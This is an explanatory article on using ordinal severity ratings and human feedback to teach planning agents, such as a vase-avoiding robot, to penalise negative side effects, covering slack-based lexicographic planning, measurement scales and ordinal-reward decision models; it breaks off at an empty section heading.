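# Ordinal severity ratings and rating-based reinforcement learning for negative side effects

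## What is a severity rating, and why would an agent need one?

A severity rating is a label from an ordered set, such as "none", "mild" or "severe", that a person uses to grade how bad an effect is. Researchers use these labels to teach robots and other artificial agents about harm that nobody described to them in advance. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a common example, a simulated robot that must cross a room quickly with vases in its way. Some vases stand on carpet and others on hard floor. Breaking a vase on carpet is rated mild, and breaking one on hard floor is rated severe.

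This robot breaks vases even though nothing in it is faulty. Its designer rewarded it for reaching the goal fast and left vases out of the reward, so breaking one doesn't reduce its reward. The breakage is a *negative side effect*, an undesired effect of an agent's action that its model or reward function leaves out. Such effects also occur outside simulations. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, which spread the mess around the house. In their taxonomy, severity ranges from effects that people can largely ignore to safety-critical failures that force a system out of service, and they conjecture that many effects lie in between. Severity ratings are most useful for these intermediate effects, since a list of forbidden actions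 would be enough if every side effect were catastrophic.

An agent has to learn from people which side effects they mind. Better sensors might help a robot detect a scratch it has just made on a wall, but they would not show whether anyone minds scratches.

### The robot's task as a Markov decision process

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* points out that most research on side effects describes the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process* or something close to it. The model has five parts, and the vase task includes an example of each.

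- A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether a vase is present, and whether the floor is carpeted.
- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The robot can move in four directions.
- The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The robot's moves succeed with probability 0.8.
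- The *reward* R(s, a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s. Each move costs 1, which is a reward of −1.
- The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and its *return* is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. An agent can compute an optimal policy by planning if it has a full model. Otherwise, it can improve its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards, which is called *reinforcement learning*.

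Suppose the straight route to the goal takes six moves and runs through a vase, while the route around it takes eight. Ignoring slips and discounting, the returns are −6 and −8, so the optimal policy breaks the vase. It would do the same if there were five vases in the way, because the reward function doesn't depend on the vases, even though the state records them.

### Collect, predict, replan

The usual remedy leaves the task reward unchanged and adds a penalty for side effects, which the agent learns from people. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) do this in three steps. The agent collects feedback on some of its actions, a statistical model predicts the penalty for the rest, and the agent plans again with the predicted penalties included.

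The middle step, prediction, is needed because nobody can grade everything. One of Anand and Saisubramanian's test problems is a simulated car on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The car can move in four directions at two speeds, which makes 1,800 combinations of cell and move. Prediction extends a person's grades to ungraded cases by using features, the properties that different situations share. In the vase task, the classifier uses only two features, whether there is a vase and whether there is carpet, so a person who grades one breakage on carpet has in effect graded all of them. But if one vase is an heirloom and another came from a supermarket, and the state doesn't record the difference, no amount of feedback will teach the robot to treat them differently.

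Finally, the labels must be converted to numbers, because the planner adds them to the cost of moving. Anand and Saisubramanian use 0, 5 and 10 for none, mild and severe. With a penalty of 5 on the vase, the six-move route has a total cost of 11, so the eight-move route is now better.

### What a yes or no leaves out

The simplest feedback is *binary approval*, in which the agent proposes an action in a state and the person accepts or rejects it. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), the journal version of the vase paper, the learner stores 0 for no side effect, 1 for mild and 2 for severe. When a person rejects an action without further comment, the rejection doesn't show whether they had a mild or a severe side effect in mind, and the learner stores a 2.

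People could try to avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which actions to reject. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare a strict rater, who rejects every action with a side effect, with a lenient one, who rejects only actions with severe side effects. The table compares both with *annotated approval*, in which the rater adds a severity label to each rejected action.

| What the action does | Strict approval | Lenient approval | Annotated approval |
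|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses an empty cell | accept | accept | accept |
| Breaks a vase on carpet | reject | accept | reject, mild |
| Breaks a vase on hard floor | reject | reject | reject, severe |

Each binary column gives the same label to two rows that a person would want to distinguish. Strict approval labels both breakages the same, so the robot has no reason to prefer breaking the vase on the carpet. This matters in Anand and Saisubramanian's vase rooms because side effects there are unavoidable. Under lenient approval, breaking that vase gets the same label as crossing an empty cell, so the robot will break it to save a single move.

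If a person answered both questions about every action, we could recover all three labels from the answers. A rating on a three-class scale therefore combines two yes-or-no judgements. Each judgement has its own *threshold*, the level of harm at which the rater moves from one label to the next. A scale with n classes has n − 1 thresholds.

### Grading an action, an outcome or a trajectory

"Mild" can describe three different things, and the same person may well grade them differently.

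Approval queries ask whether an *action* is acceptable in a given state, such as moving left from the robot's current position. The robot's moves do not always succeed, so the same action in the same state may break a vase one time and leave it intact the next. Whoever grades the action therefore has to weigh both the likelihood and the extent of damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that people may find it hard to judge actions in isolation, because a single move reveals little about what the agent is doing overall.

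Grading the *outcome* is easier in this respect, because the rater only has to say how bad it is that the vase lies in pieces on the hard floor. But the grade no longer reflects how likely that outcome is, so the planner has to get that probability from its own model before it can compare actions.

The third option is to grade a whole *trajectory*, or a segment of one. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects at this level, as events that occur, with some probability, when an agent follows a given trajectory in a given environment. An effect that appears immediately after one action is the special case of a trajectory one step long. The general definition also covers harm that builds up. A robot that crosses a lawn along the same line every day wears a bare path into the grass, though no single crossing deserves a bad grade. Rating-based reinforcement learning, which learns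 a reward function from grades on short stretches of behaviour, also works with segments. The drawback is that one grade covers many steps. If a clip shows ten moves and two broken vases and the rater marks it "severe", the label alone does not show which moves were at fault, or whether the rater objected to one of the breakages or to the pair.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

People's grades are labels, whatever they are grading, but the planner needs numbers. There are several types of scale in measurement theory, and the type determines which arithmetic operations on the numbers are meaningful.

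An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of its values. On a severity scale, for example, severe is worse than mild, but the scale doesn't specify by how much. Numbering three severity labels 0, 1 and 2 records the same judgements as numbering them 0, 1 and 500, because any renumbering that preserves the order preserves all the information.

On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. Multiplying every value by a positive constant and then adding another constant gives an equally valid interval scale, which is how Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit.

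A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another. The cost of replacing a vase is measured on a ratio scale. A $40 vase costs twice as much as a $20 vase, and this is still true after both prices are converted to euros. Multiplying by a positive constant, as currency conversion does, is the only transformation that preserves a ratio scale.

The planner in the vase example adds penalties to movement costs and compares the totals. This requires a *cardinal penalty*, a number whose size matters, which an ordinal label does not provide.

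Survey researchers face a version of this difficulty. In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert proposed measuring attitudes by asking people how far they agreed with each of several statements, typically on five points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and adding up the answers. Strictly, a *Likert scale* is the whole set of statements with its total score, but people now very commonly use the name for any single question with five or seven ordered answers. Each answer on its own is ordinal. Adding or averaging the answers treats the steps between them as equal, and methodologists have long argued about when that is acceptable.

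### What users say they will tolerate

A 2021 survey suggests that people object to some side effects more than others, which gives an agent a reason to distinguish between them. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes the survey, which ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Five hundred people filled in a preliminary questionnaire, 300 of them were invited to two further surveys, and each of those yielded 183 valid responses. One was about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall while it cleans the floor. The other was about an autonomous vehicle that drives fast through potholes, which makes the ride bumpy, and brakes harshly at stop signs, which jerks the passengers. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, give detailed figures for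 what looks like the same survey, though they count 180 valid responses per domain.

Survey respondents reported whether they would tolerate these effects, none safety-critical, and how the effects influenced their trust in the system. They also reported whether they would help reduce the effects, for instance by giving feedback or rearranging the environment, and whether they would accept somewhat worse performance in exchange, such as a longer route.

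Tolerance fell as the effect got worse. About 88% of respondents (roughly 158 people) would put up with the bumpy ride, but only 57% (roughly 103) would put up with the hard braking. For the household robot, the figure was 77%. The comparison between the vehicle's two faults is more informative because the machine is the same in both cases. However, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein themselves classed the braking as more severe. Respondents may also have seen hard braking as a sign of bad driving, which is a different complaint from discomfort, and they answered an online survey without feeling the braking it described.

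Individuals also differed a good deal. Respondents rated their tolerance from 1 to 5, with 5 the most tolerant. The average was 3.06 for the household robot and 3.17 for the vehicle, treating the five points as equally spaced. For the robot, 66% chose 3 or more, so about a third chose 1 or 2. Roughly half of respondents in each domain said that the side effects made no difference to their trust. Another 34% for the robot and 43% for the vehicle said that their trust might suffer if the effects did not diminish over time.

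Respondents were generally willing to accept a longer route to avoid a side effect, more so for the vehicle, which Saisubramanian attributes to human drivers doing the same. But a planner needs a specific number of extra minutes that avoiding one jolt is worth. Neither "mild" nor a score of 3 provides that number, so somebody has to decide what numbers the labels stand for. The spread in the scores also raises doubts about whether two people mean the same thing by "severe", and whether one person means the same thing by it a week later. Somebody also has to choose how many labels to offer. Three classes give a robot more information than two, and ten might give it more still, provided that people can use the extra classes consistently and that the added detail is worth their time.

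## How have planners used "mild" and "severe" labels to avoid side effects?

Planners have used severity labels to build a second reward function that holds the penalties for side effects, separate from the reward for the task. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed this design, and the 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues develops it at length. The robot in the vase example added penalties to movement costs and minimised the total, whereas the 2020 design puts the task first. The agent then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a stated amount, called the *slack*, on the task.

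### Why the penalties stay separate

The standard example in this work is a robot that has to push a box across a room as fast as possible and dirties a rug that its model omits. The designers represent the harm of taking action a in state s with a separate penalty function, R_N(s, a).

A single combined reward would have to weigh seconds of delay against dirt on a rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues prefer to avoid this because the two quantities may have different units, and because the weights take a lot of tuning without guaranteeing how well the agent still does its task. They also point out that changing the reward function of a deployed system means evaluating it extensively again, whereas a separate penalty function leaves the task reward intact. This second argument seems weaker, since the robot's behaviour changes either way and people will presumably want to test it.

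The planner handles the two functions in *lexicographic* order, meaning that the second matters only when plans tie on the first. Applied strictly, this would let the robot spare the rug only when two routes were equally fast. In 2015 Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened the order by adding slack. Their example was a semi-autonomous car whose driver wants to arrive soon but dislikes steering, and who may accept a slightly slower route if the car can drive more of it by itself. They also proved that, for some problems, no choice of weights on the separate rewards reproduces the plan that lexicographic planning selects.

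### How much the task may lose

Let V₁(π) be the expected return on the task when the agent follows policy π from its starting state, and let V₁* be the highest such return. With slack δ, the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected side-effect penalty among those that satisfy

V₁* − V₁(π) ≤ δ.

In the vase example, the direct route had a return of −6 and the detour −8, so the planner can take the detour only if the slack δ is at least 2. With a slack of 1, it can't take the detour however valuable the vase is, because δ limits how much task return it can give up to avoid side effects.

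Users can set δ according to their own tolerance. Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm that estimates it:

1. Find the best policy for the task and note its expected return.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect, find the best policy again, and note its return.
3. Set δ to the absolute difference between the two returns. If the agent can't complete the task with the remaining actions, set δ to infinity.

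They prove that this gives the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid all side effects, when avoiding them all is possible. The algorithm can run only after the agent has learned which actions cause harm. It also doesn't use severity. Step 2 removes actions with mild side effects as well as those with severe ones, so a long detour around a trivial stain raises δ as much as an equally long detour around an heirloom.

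The algorithm also doesn't check whether using the last part of the slack reduces side effects enough to justify the lost task value. Suppose an agent must give up 50% of its task value to avoid all side effects, but could give up 25% and be left with an expected penalty of only 3. The algorithm returns the policy that gives up 50%. The researchers who gave this example concede that many users would not want that trade.

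A planner usually chooses actions state by state, so it needs a limit for single actions as well as one for the whole plan. Wray and colleagues permit an action only if its task value is within η = (1 − γ)δ of the best action's value in that state, where γ is the discount factor and δ is the slack, the most task value the whole plan may lose. Even if the agent loses η at every step, its total loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ. The 2022 article gives the same rule.

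The guarantee is safe but very restrictive, as the vase example shows. With γ = 0.95, the discounted costs of the six-move and eight-move routes are 5.30 and 6.73, so the algorithm sets the slack at 1.43. Each action may use only a twentieth of that, about 0.07. But the robot uses the whole 1.43 in a single decision when it steps sideways to go around the vase, so the rule, applied literally, forbids the detour that the slack was meant to allow. Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee that can be relaxed in practice.

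Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, argue more generally that limits on single actions exclude too many plans, and that the resulting plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan within the slack. Their planner applies the limit to the plan as a whole, as in the formula above. The best plan may then involve chance. If a detour loses 1 and the slack is 0.3, the robot can't always take the detour, but it can take it with probability 0.3, which reduces the expected damage by 30%. This satisfies the formula, although an owner might find it odd that the robot dirties the rug on some days but not others.

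### What strict and lenient raters teach

The agent learns the penalty function from feedback, and some formats give it more information about severity than others. In the most informative format, the agent picks a state and an action at random, and the rater replies with the exact penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues regard this as unrealistic, because people can't be expected to give exact penalties for randomly chosen actions. In their experiments, however, the penalty can only be 0, 5 or 10, as in the vase example. A rater who replied "none", "mild" or "severe" would give the learner the same information, as long as the designers had already assigned a number to each label. The results for exact penalties therefore also show how well three-class severity ratings can work when the rater never makes a mistake.

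Strict approval rejects every side effect, while lenient approval rejects only severe ones. Both store 0 for an accepted action and a fixed penalty k for a rejected one. The researchers set k to 10, the highest penalty in the problem.

| Feedback | No side effect | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Strict approval | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lenient approval | 0 | 0 | 10 |

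If a mild action has a true penalty of 5, the agent is off by 5 with either rater: it learns a penalty of 10 from the strict rater, who rejects the action, and 0 from the lenient rater, who accepts it.

With *corrections*, the rater watches the robot carry out its fastest plan and, when the robot is about to do something unacceptable, stops it and names a better action. The learner stores 0 for the named action and 10 for all the others in that state, including any that were harmless. If every available action does some damage, the rater names the least damaging one, which the learner records as free of side effects. Corrections therefore don't distinguish degrees of harm, though they identify a good action in each state where the rater steps in.

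The values of 5 for mild and 10 for severe side effects come from *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), a short abstract that tested the method on a driving task. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) kept the same values. The researchers chose them without any user saying that a severe side effect is exactly twice as bad as a mild one, and other values can lead to different behaviour.

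### Predicting penalties for ungraded actions

The 2022 method uses the stored penalties to predict penalties for ungraded cases with a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases into groups through a series of checks on their features, such as whether there is a puddle, and predicts a penalty for each group. The researchers tried random settings for the forest, tested each by *three-fold cross-validation* (training on two thirds of the data and predicting the remaining third, in rotation), and kept the settings with the lowest mean squared error.

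Because this is regression, the output can be a number that matches no label. If half of the graded actions with the same features were harmless and half were severe, the forest will predict a value close to 5, which is also what it predicts for an action that is always mild. Anand and Saisubramanian later used a random forest that predicts a label and then converts it to a penalty. This avoids in-between numbers, but the forest has to pick one label for the whole mixed group.

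Such mixed groups arise when the agent's features are too coarse. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this by removing the type of surface from the box-pushing features, which left only whether the robot was pushing the box. In the driving task, they removed puddles and pedestrians from the features, leaving only the car's speed. The agents then became worse at avoiding side effects.

### When every side effect is avoidable

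The main experiments used two simulated tasks, each with five test instances on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. In the box-pushing task, every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface counts as a mild side effect, and pushing it over another type counts as a severe one. The instances differ in where the box starts and where the sensitive surfaces are. In the driving task, a move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which is severe if a pedestrian is nearby and mild otherwise. The car can always prevent this by slowing down.

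The agents could ask up to 7,000 questions, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. The raters were simulated, so the answers contained no slips or changes of mind. For comparison, one agent learned nothing about side effects and another was given the true penalties from the start. The article shows the results as graphs, so it is easier to compare the formats than to read exact figures.

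Exact penalties and strict approval both reduced side effects substantially after 500 questions. Corrections also worked well and needed little feedback, because each one directly identifies an acceptable action. Lenient approval did worse.

Strict approval succeeded here even though it got every mild penalty wrong, because the estimation algorithm sets the slack high enough for the agent to avoid every side effect. A policy without side effects has a total penalty of zero, which is the lowest possible whether a mild effect counts as 5 or as 10. The agent therefore only has to know which actions do harm, and a strict rater reports all of them. A lenient rater leaves out the mild ones, so the car learns no penalty for splashing an empty pavement and has no reason to slow down there.

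The researchers also tried smaller amounts of slack, starting at 40% of the algorithm's value. Side effects tended to decrease as the slack grew, while the cost of the task changed very little. In most instances the algorithm's slack was within 15% of the expected task cost, so avoiding all harm required only a fairly small increase in that cost. These grids are therefore a favourable test for a method that puts the task first.

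The researchers also compared their planner with a weighted-sum method adapted from work by Krakovna and colleagues. It performed poorly with learned penalties at every feedback budget, but sometimes came close to the fully informed agent when given the true penalties. These results are limited evidence against weighted sums in general, because the researchers had to modify the original method, whose assumptions don't hold in these tasks, and they report results for only one weight.

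### When some harm is unavoidable

For the second set of tests, the researchers arranged the box-pushing grids so that the agent could not reach the goal by crossing only harmless floor. They left out the driving task because a car can always avoid side effects by slowing down. The algorithm for estimating the slack returned infinity in these grids, so they set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, based on what they had observed when side effects were avoidable.

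When the harm was unavoidable, strict approval did worse than when it was avoidable, while exact penalties, lenient approval and corrections performed about the same. The researchers attribute the change to the fact that strict approval can't distinguish mild side effects from severe ones. For example, if the slack allows both a route with three mild pushes and a route with two severe ones, a planner that penalizes every push equally would prefer the two severe pushes.

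| Route | True penalty | After strict approval | After lenient approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mild pushes | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Two severe pushes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

After strict approval, the planner in effect counts side effects, so it takes the route with two severe ones. After lenient approval, it chooses correctly, but partly by luck, because a route with ten mild pushes would also have a learned penalty of 0, although its true penalty is 50.

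This is the best evidence in the early work that a planner benefits from distinguishing mild from severe side effects, but it comes from a single simulated task with error-free raters. The designers also used the same numbers to define the true harm and to score the results. If they had set a severe effect at 6 instead of 10, two severe pushes would have counted as less harmful than three mild ones, and strict approval would have led to the correct route in the example.

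In learning from demonstrations, a person shows complete ways of doing the task, and the learner stores a penalty of 10 wherever the robot's own plan differs. By contrast, this format was unreliable when harm was avoidable, even with more demonstrations, but matched the other formats when harm was unavoidable. A ranking of feedback formats from one kind of problem may therefore not hold in another.

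Replanning has little to offer if a rug covers the entire floor. For such cases the 2022 article proposes changing the environment, for instance by putting a protective sheet over the rug. A person chooses the change with the highest value of

(reduction in side-effect penalty) − (cost of the change).

A second driving task uses the severity numbers differently, by weighing them against the cost of repairs. Driving fast through a shallow pothole has a penalty of 2 and through a deep one a penalty of 5, while filling either has a cost of 2. If the car crosses a pothole only once, filling a shallow one gains nothing and filling a deep one gains 3. The researchers spread the repair cost over repeated trips, which makes repairs more attractive. But they have to assume that penalties and repair costs share a unit, an assumption that the lexicographic planner was designed to avoid.

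### Which side effects the method can handle

The feedback method applies to side effects that appear immediately after an action. Its penalty function assigns a number to each state-action pair, so it can represent gradual damage only if that damage is the sum of separate amounts. The damage from a robot wearing a bare path into a lawn may not add up this way, because the hundredth crossing can do more harm than the first. Anand and Saisubramanian cite a 2023 paper by Srivastava and colleagues on side effects of this kind.

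Saisubramanian and colleagues also assume that side effects are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always causes the same one. Where one state in the model stands for several real situations of different severity, they suggest using an expected penalty. This requires knowing how likely each situation is, and it gives a small chance of severe harm the same penalty as a milder harm that is certain.

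The method is meant for side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. An agent that puts its task first will cause a side effect of any severity if avoiding it would exceed the slack. That may be tolerable when the result is a dirty rug or a wet pedestrian, but the researchers say the order of priorities may have to change where people could get hurt.

Later work builds on these experiments. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) applies human feedback and slack to teams of agents. Anand and Saisubramanian add severity labels to rejections and let the agent choose which feedback format to request.

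## Why is the order of severity not enough to choose an action?

A planner can tell from the order of the labels that breaking one vase on hard floor is worse than breaking one on carpet, but not whether one breakage on hard floor is worse than three on carpet. It may face such choices whenever some harm is unavoidable. The plan then depends on the numbers the designers assign to the labels, and two sets of numbers in the same order can produce opposite plans.

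### Three mild effects or one severe one

Suppose that two routes are equally long. One breaks three vases on carpet, which the rater labeled mild, and the other breaks one vase on hard floor, which the rater labeled severe. With penalties of 5 for mild and 10 for severe, the totals are 15 and 10, so the planner takes the route with the severe breakage. With penalties of 1 and 10, the totals are 3 and 10, so it takes the route with the three mild breakages. Both scales are consistent with the rater's labels because both rank severe above mild.

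In general, let m be the penalty for a mild effect and s the penalty for a severe one. A plan with k mild effects has a total penalty of km, which equals the penalty for one severe effect when s/m = k. A severe effect is therefore as bad as two mild ones on the first scale and ten on the second. If s/m is larger than k, the planner chooses the k mild effects, and if it is smaller, the planner chooses the severe one.

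*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example of the same problem with rewards. An agent can stay where it is and collect the middle reward at every step. Or it can collect the top reward, with a 50% chance of landing in a second state, where it receives the lowest reward for one step before returning. With a discount factor of 0.5 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the risky policy is better, worth 3.2 compared with 2 for the steady one. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, which have the same order, the steady policy is better, worth 18 compared with 16.

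### A certain mild effect or a risk of a severe one

Because robots can slip, a planner often has to compare a certain harm with a possible one. Let m be the penalty for a mild effect and s the penalty for a severe one. A severe effect with probability p has an expected penalty of ps, which equals the penalty for a certain mild effect when p = m/s. This break-even probability is 0.5 on the first scale and 0.1 on the second. If a route has a 30% chance of breaking a vase on hard floor, its expected penalty is 3 on both scales. Breaking a vase on carpet has a penalty of 5 on the first scale and 1 on the second. The robot therefore takes the risk on the first scale, but deliberately breaks a vase on carpet on the second.

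Standard decision theory assumes that a break-even probability always exists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that this is the *continuity* axiom. For any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for certain. Together with three other axioms, continuity implies that a person's choices maximise the expected value of a number attached to each outcome. Those numbers form an interval scale, which carries more information than an order.

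A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favour a dangerous action. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare three trips: one ends in a crash halfway, one never leaves the parking space, and one arrives safely. The researchers calculated the crash risk at which driving has the same expected return as staying parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed this calculation, seven ranked the crash above staying parked. The other two ranked the trips correctly, but even the more cautious of them would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US.

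### When the absolute size of a penalty matters

In the examples so far, only the ratio of the two penalties affected the choice. If the planner adds penalties to movement costs, their absolute size also matters, because it determines how many extra moves are worth making to avoid an effect. Suppose a detour adds seven moves, each with a cost of 1, and avoids one mild effect. The detour is worth taking if the mild penalty is 10, but not if it is 5.

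| Penalties (mild, severe) | One severe effect or three mild ones? | Seven extra moves or one mild effect? | Break-even risk of a severe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10 | one severe | one mild effect | 0.5 |
| 10, 20 | one severe | seven extra moves | 0.5 |
| 1, 10 | three mild | one mild effect | 0.1 |

Doubling both penalties changes only the decision about the detour. Changing the weight on the penalties can have the same effect. For their weighted-sum baseline, Saisubramanian and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. At that weight, a severe penalty of 10 is worth eight moves, so a seven-move detour to avoid it is justified. The detour is no longer justified at a weight of 0.5, because the penalty is then worth only five moves.

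Task-first planning lets the agent give up a limited amount of task value, called the slack, to reduce side effects. Multiplying both penalties by the same number, such as 10, doesn't change which plan it chooses, because every plan's total penalty is multiplied by that number too. If the slack covers seven extra moves, the planner takes the detour even to avoid a penalty of 0.01. The ratio between the penalties still matters, because the plans within the slack may include one with three mild effects and another with one severe effect.

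Weng also proved that if a reward function has only one non-zero value, the size of that value doesn't affect the optimal policy. So after binary approval feedback, a task-first planner would behave the same whether the learner stored 1, 10 or 1,000 for each rejected action. The choice would matter in a weighted sum, because the penalty for moving is a second non-zero value.

Adding a constant to every penalty is riskier than multiplying every penalty by one. Weng showed in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that adding the same amount to every reward leaves preferences between policies unchanged, unless the process can reach an end state. The vase task ends when the robot reaches the goal. Suppose the designers add 5 to all three penalties, so that "none" is 5, mild is 10 and severe is 15. The six-move route that breaks a vase on carpet now has a lower total side-effect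 penalty (35) than the harmless eight-move route (40). The penalty for "none" therefore has to stay at zero, so a task-first planner needs only one number, the ratio s/m. A weighted sum needs two, because it must also set how many moves each penalty is worth.

### Choices that the order does settle

Some comparisons have the same result on every scale. If a plan causes M mild and S severe effects, its total penalty is

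mM + sS = m(M + S) + (s − m)S.

Both m and s − m are positive on any scale that respects the order. So if one plan has no more harmful effects in total than another, and no more severe ones, its penalty can't be higher. For example, two mild effects are better than two severe ones whatever the values of m and s, and one mild and one severe effect are also better than two severe ones. But we can't rank three mild effects against one severe effect from the order alone, because the first plan has more harmful effects and the second has more severe ones.

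This test, called *dominance*, belongs to a family of models that Weng introduced, *Markov decision processes with ordinal rewards*. Each action has a label instead of a number, and the planner represents a policy by the expected frequency of each label, with later occurrences discounted. In one example, a robot has to cross hostile ground, and the labels run from "safe" to "very dangerous". *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. These agents store the expected frequency of each label.

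Dominance leaves many pairs of plans unranked. Weng proved that ranking them all brings numbers back if the ranking has three properties:

- It is complete and consistent, so that any two plans are comparable and there are no cycles.
- Adding the same effect to two plans never changes which is better.
- Any advantage, repeated often enough, can outweigh any disadvantage.

If all three properties hold, each label can be given a number so that the better plan always has the better total. Any rule that avoids such numbers must lack at least one of the properties, as dominance lacks completeness.

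### Severe before mild, at any price

A planner can instead give severe effects strict priority by minimising their expected number first and considering mild effects only to break ties. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed algorithms that learn such policies for any number of ranked rewards. Designers who use these algorithms don't have to know in advance how safe the agent can be, whereas methods that cap harm need a limit from the start.

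This rule gives up the third property, so no number of mild effects outweighs a severe one. Suppose one route breaks fifty vases on carpet, and another breaks none but has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase on hard floor. Strict priority selects the first route. Shakerinava and colleagues state the principle as an axiom called "Safety First", under which any plan with a chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe plan. The axiom violates continuity because it allows no break-even probability, and no finite ratio of penalties can represent it in general. The paper recommends strict priority only for objectives that nobody would trade off. Avoiding broken vases is hardly such an objective, and the paper concedes that such objectives may be less common in practice.

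A finite ratio can still be enough for a particular problem. If every effect is certain and no plan has more than ten mild effects, a ratio of 11 always leads to the same choice as strict priority. With the one-in-a-million risk and fifty vases, the ratio would have to exceed 50 million.

Strict priority can also stop an agent from doing its task. Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated grid where the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for entering unsafe squares, and moves in a random direction 10% of the time. One of their learners was the safest of all the methods tested but never earned any reward. This failure isn't inevitable, since two of their other learners earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the competing methods.

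In practice, even strict priority requires some numbers. Two estimates of expected harm are almost never exactly equal, so the algorithms treat actions as tied when their values differ by less than a small tolerance. Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the top priority is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, the same relation that links the limit on single actions to the slack in task-first planning. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies a more deliberate relaxation, in which designers set a threshold beyond which further improvement doesn't count. If they accepted a 1% chance of a severe effect, for example, the planner would minimise mild effects among all plans that meet this standard. This seems more sensible than strict priority for household robots, but it is harder to learn. Tercan and Prabhu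 found that versions based on Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, lose Q-learning's theoretical guarantees and can fail to reach the goal.

Priorities can commit an agent to more than people intend. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the order of priorities depend on where the agent is. In its example, a car in a construction zone puts avoiding uneven surfaces first, pedestrian safety second and speed last. Taken literally, this car would accept any risk to pedestrians to avoid a few more metres of rough road, which is surely not what the researchers want.

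### Comparing plans by a typical label

Weng later proposed ranking plans by a *quantile*, such as the median label. The designer chooses a proportion, and the planner sorts a plan's labels from worst to best and takes the label at that point. The median would be useless in the vase room, where most moves break nothing, because almost every plan would score "none". A lower proportion such as 5% is stricter, but the rule still ignores any labels worse than the one it selects. Without discounting, a plan with four severe breakages in 100 moves would score "none" if the other 96 moves were harmless, the same as a plan with no breakages.

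Quantiles also lack the second property. In an example adapted from Weng to severity labels, 48% of plan A's labels are "severe" and 52% are "none", while 38% of plan B's are "severe" and 62% are "mild". A is better because its median is "none" and B's is "mild". Suppose that an earlier action leads to this choice half of the time, and otherwise to a situation where 60% of the labels are "severe" and 40% are "mild". Over both possibilities, 54% of the labels are "severe" with A and 49% with B. A's median is then "severe" and B's is "mild", so B is better. The best plan therefore depends on whether the planner chooses before or after it knows which situation the earlier action led to.

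Another rule draws one label at random from each of two plans and favours the plan more likely to have the better label. This rule can produce cycles. In an example that Weng adapted, with five possible labels, plan A has 51 second-best labels and 49 of the worst, plan B has 100 middle ones, and plan C has 49 of the best and 51 second-worst. A beats B and B beats C, each 51% of the time, yet C beats A about 74% of the time. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) uses the *Borda score*, which combines an action's comparisons with all the other available ones. Giving each action a single score rules out cycles, but the score depends on which other actions are available, so adding a third action can reverse the ranking of the first two.

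### Penalties from a reference path

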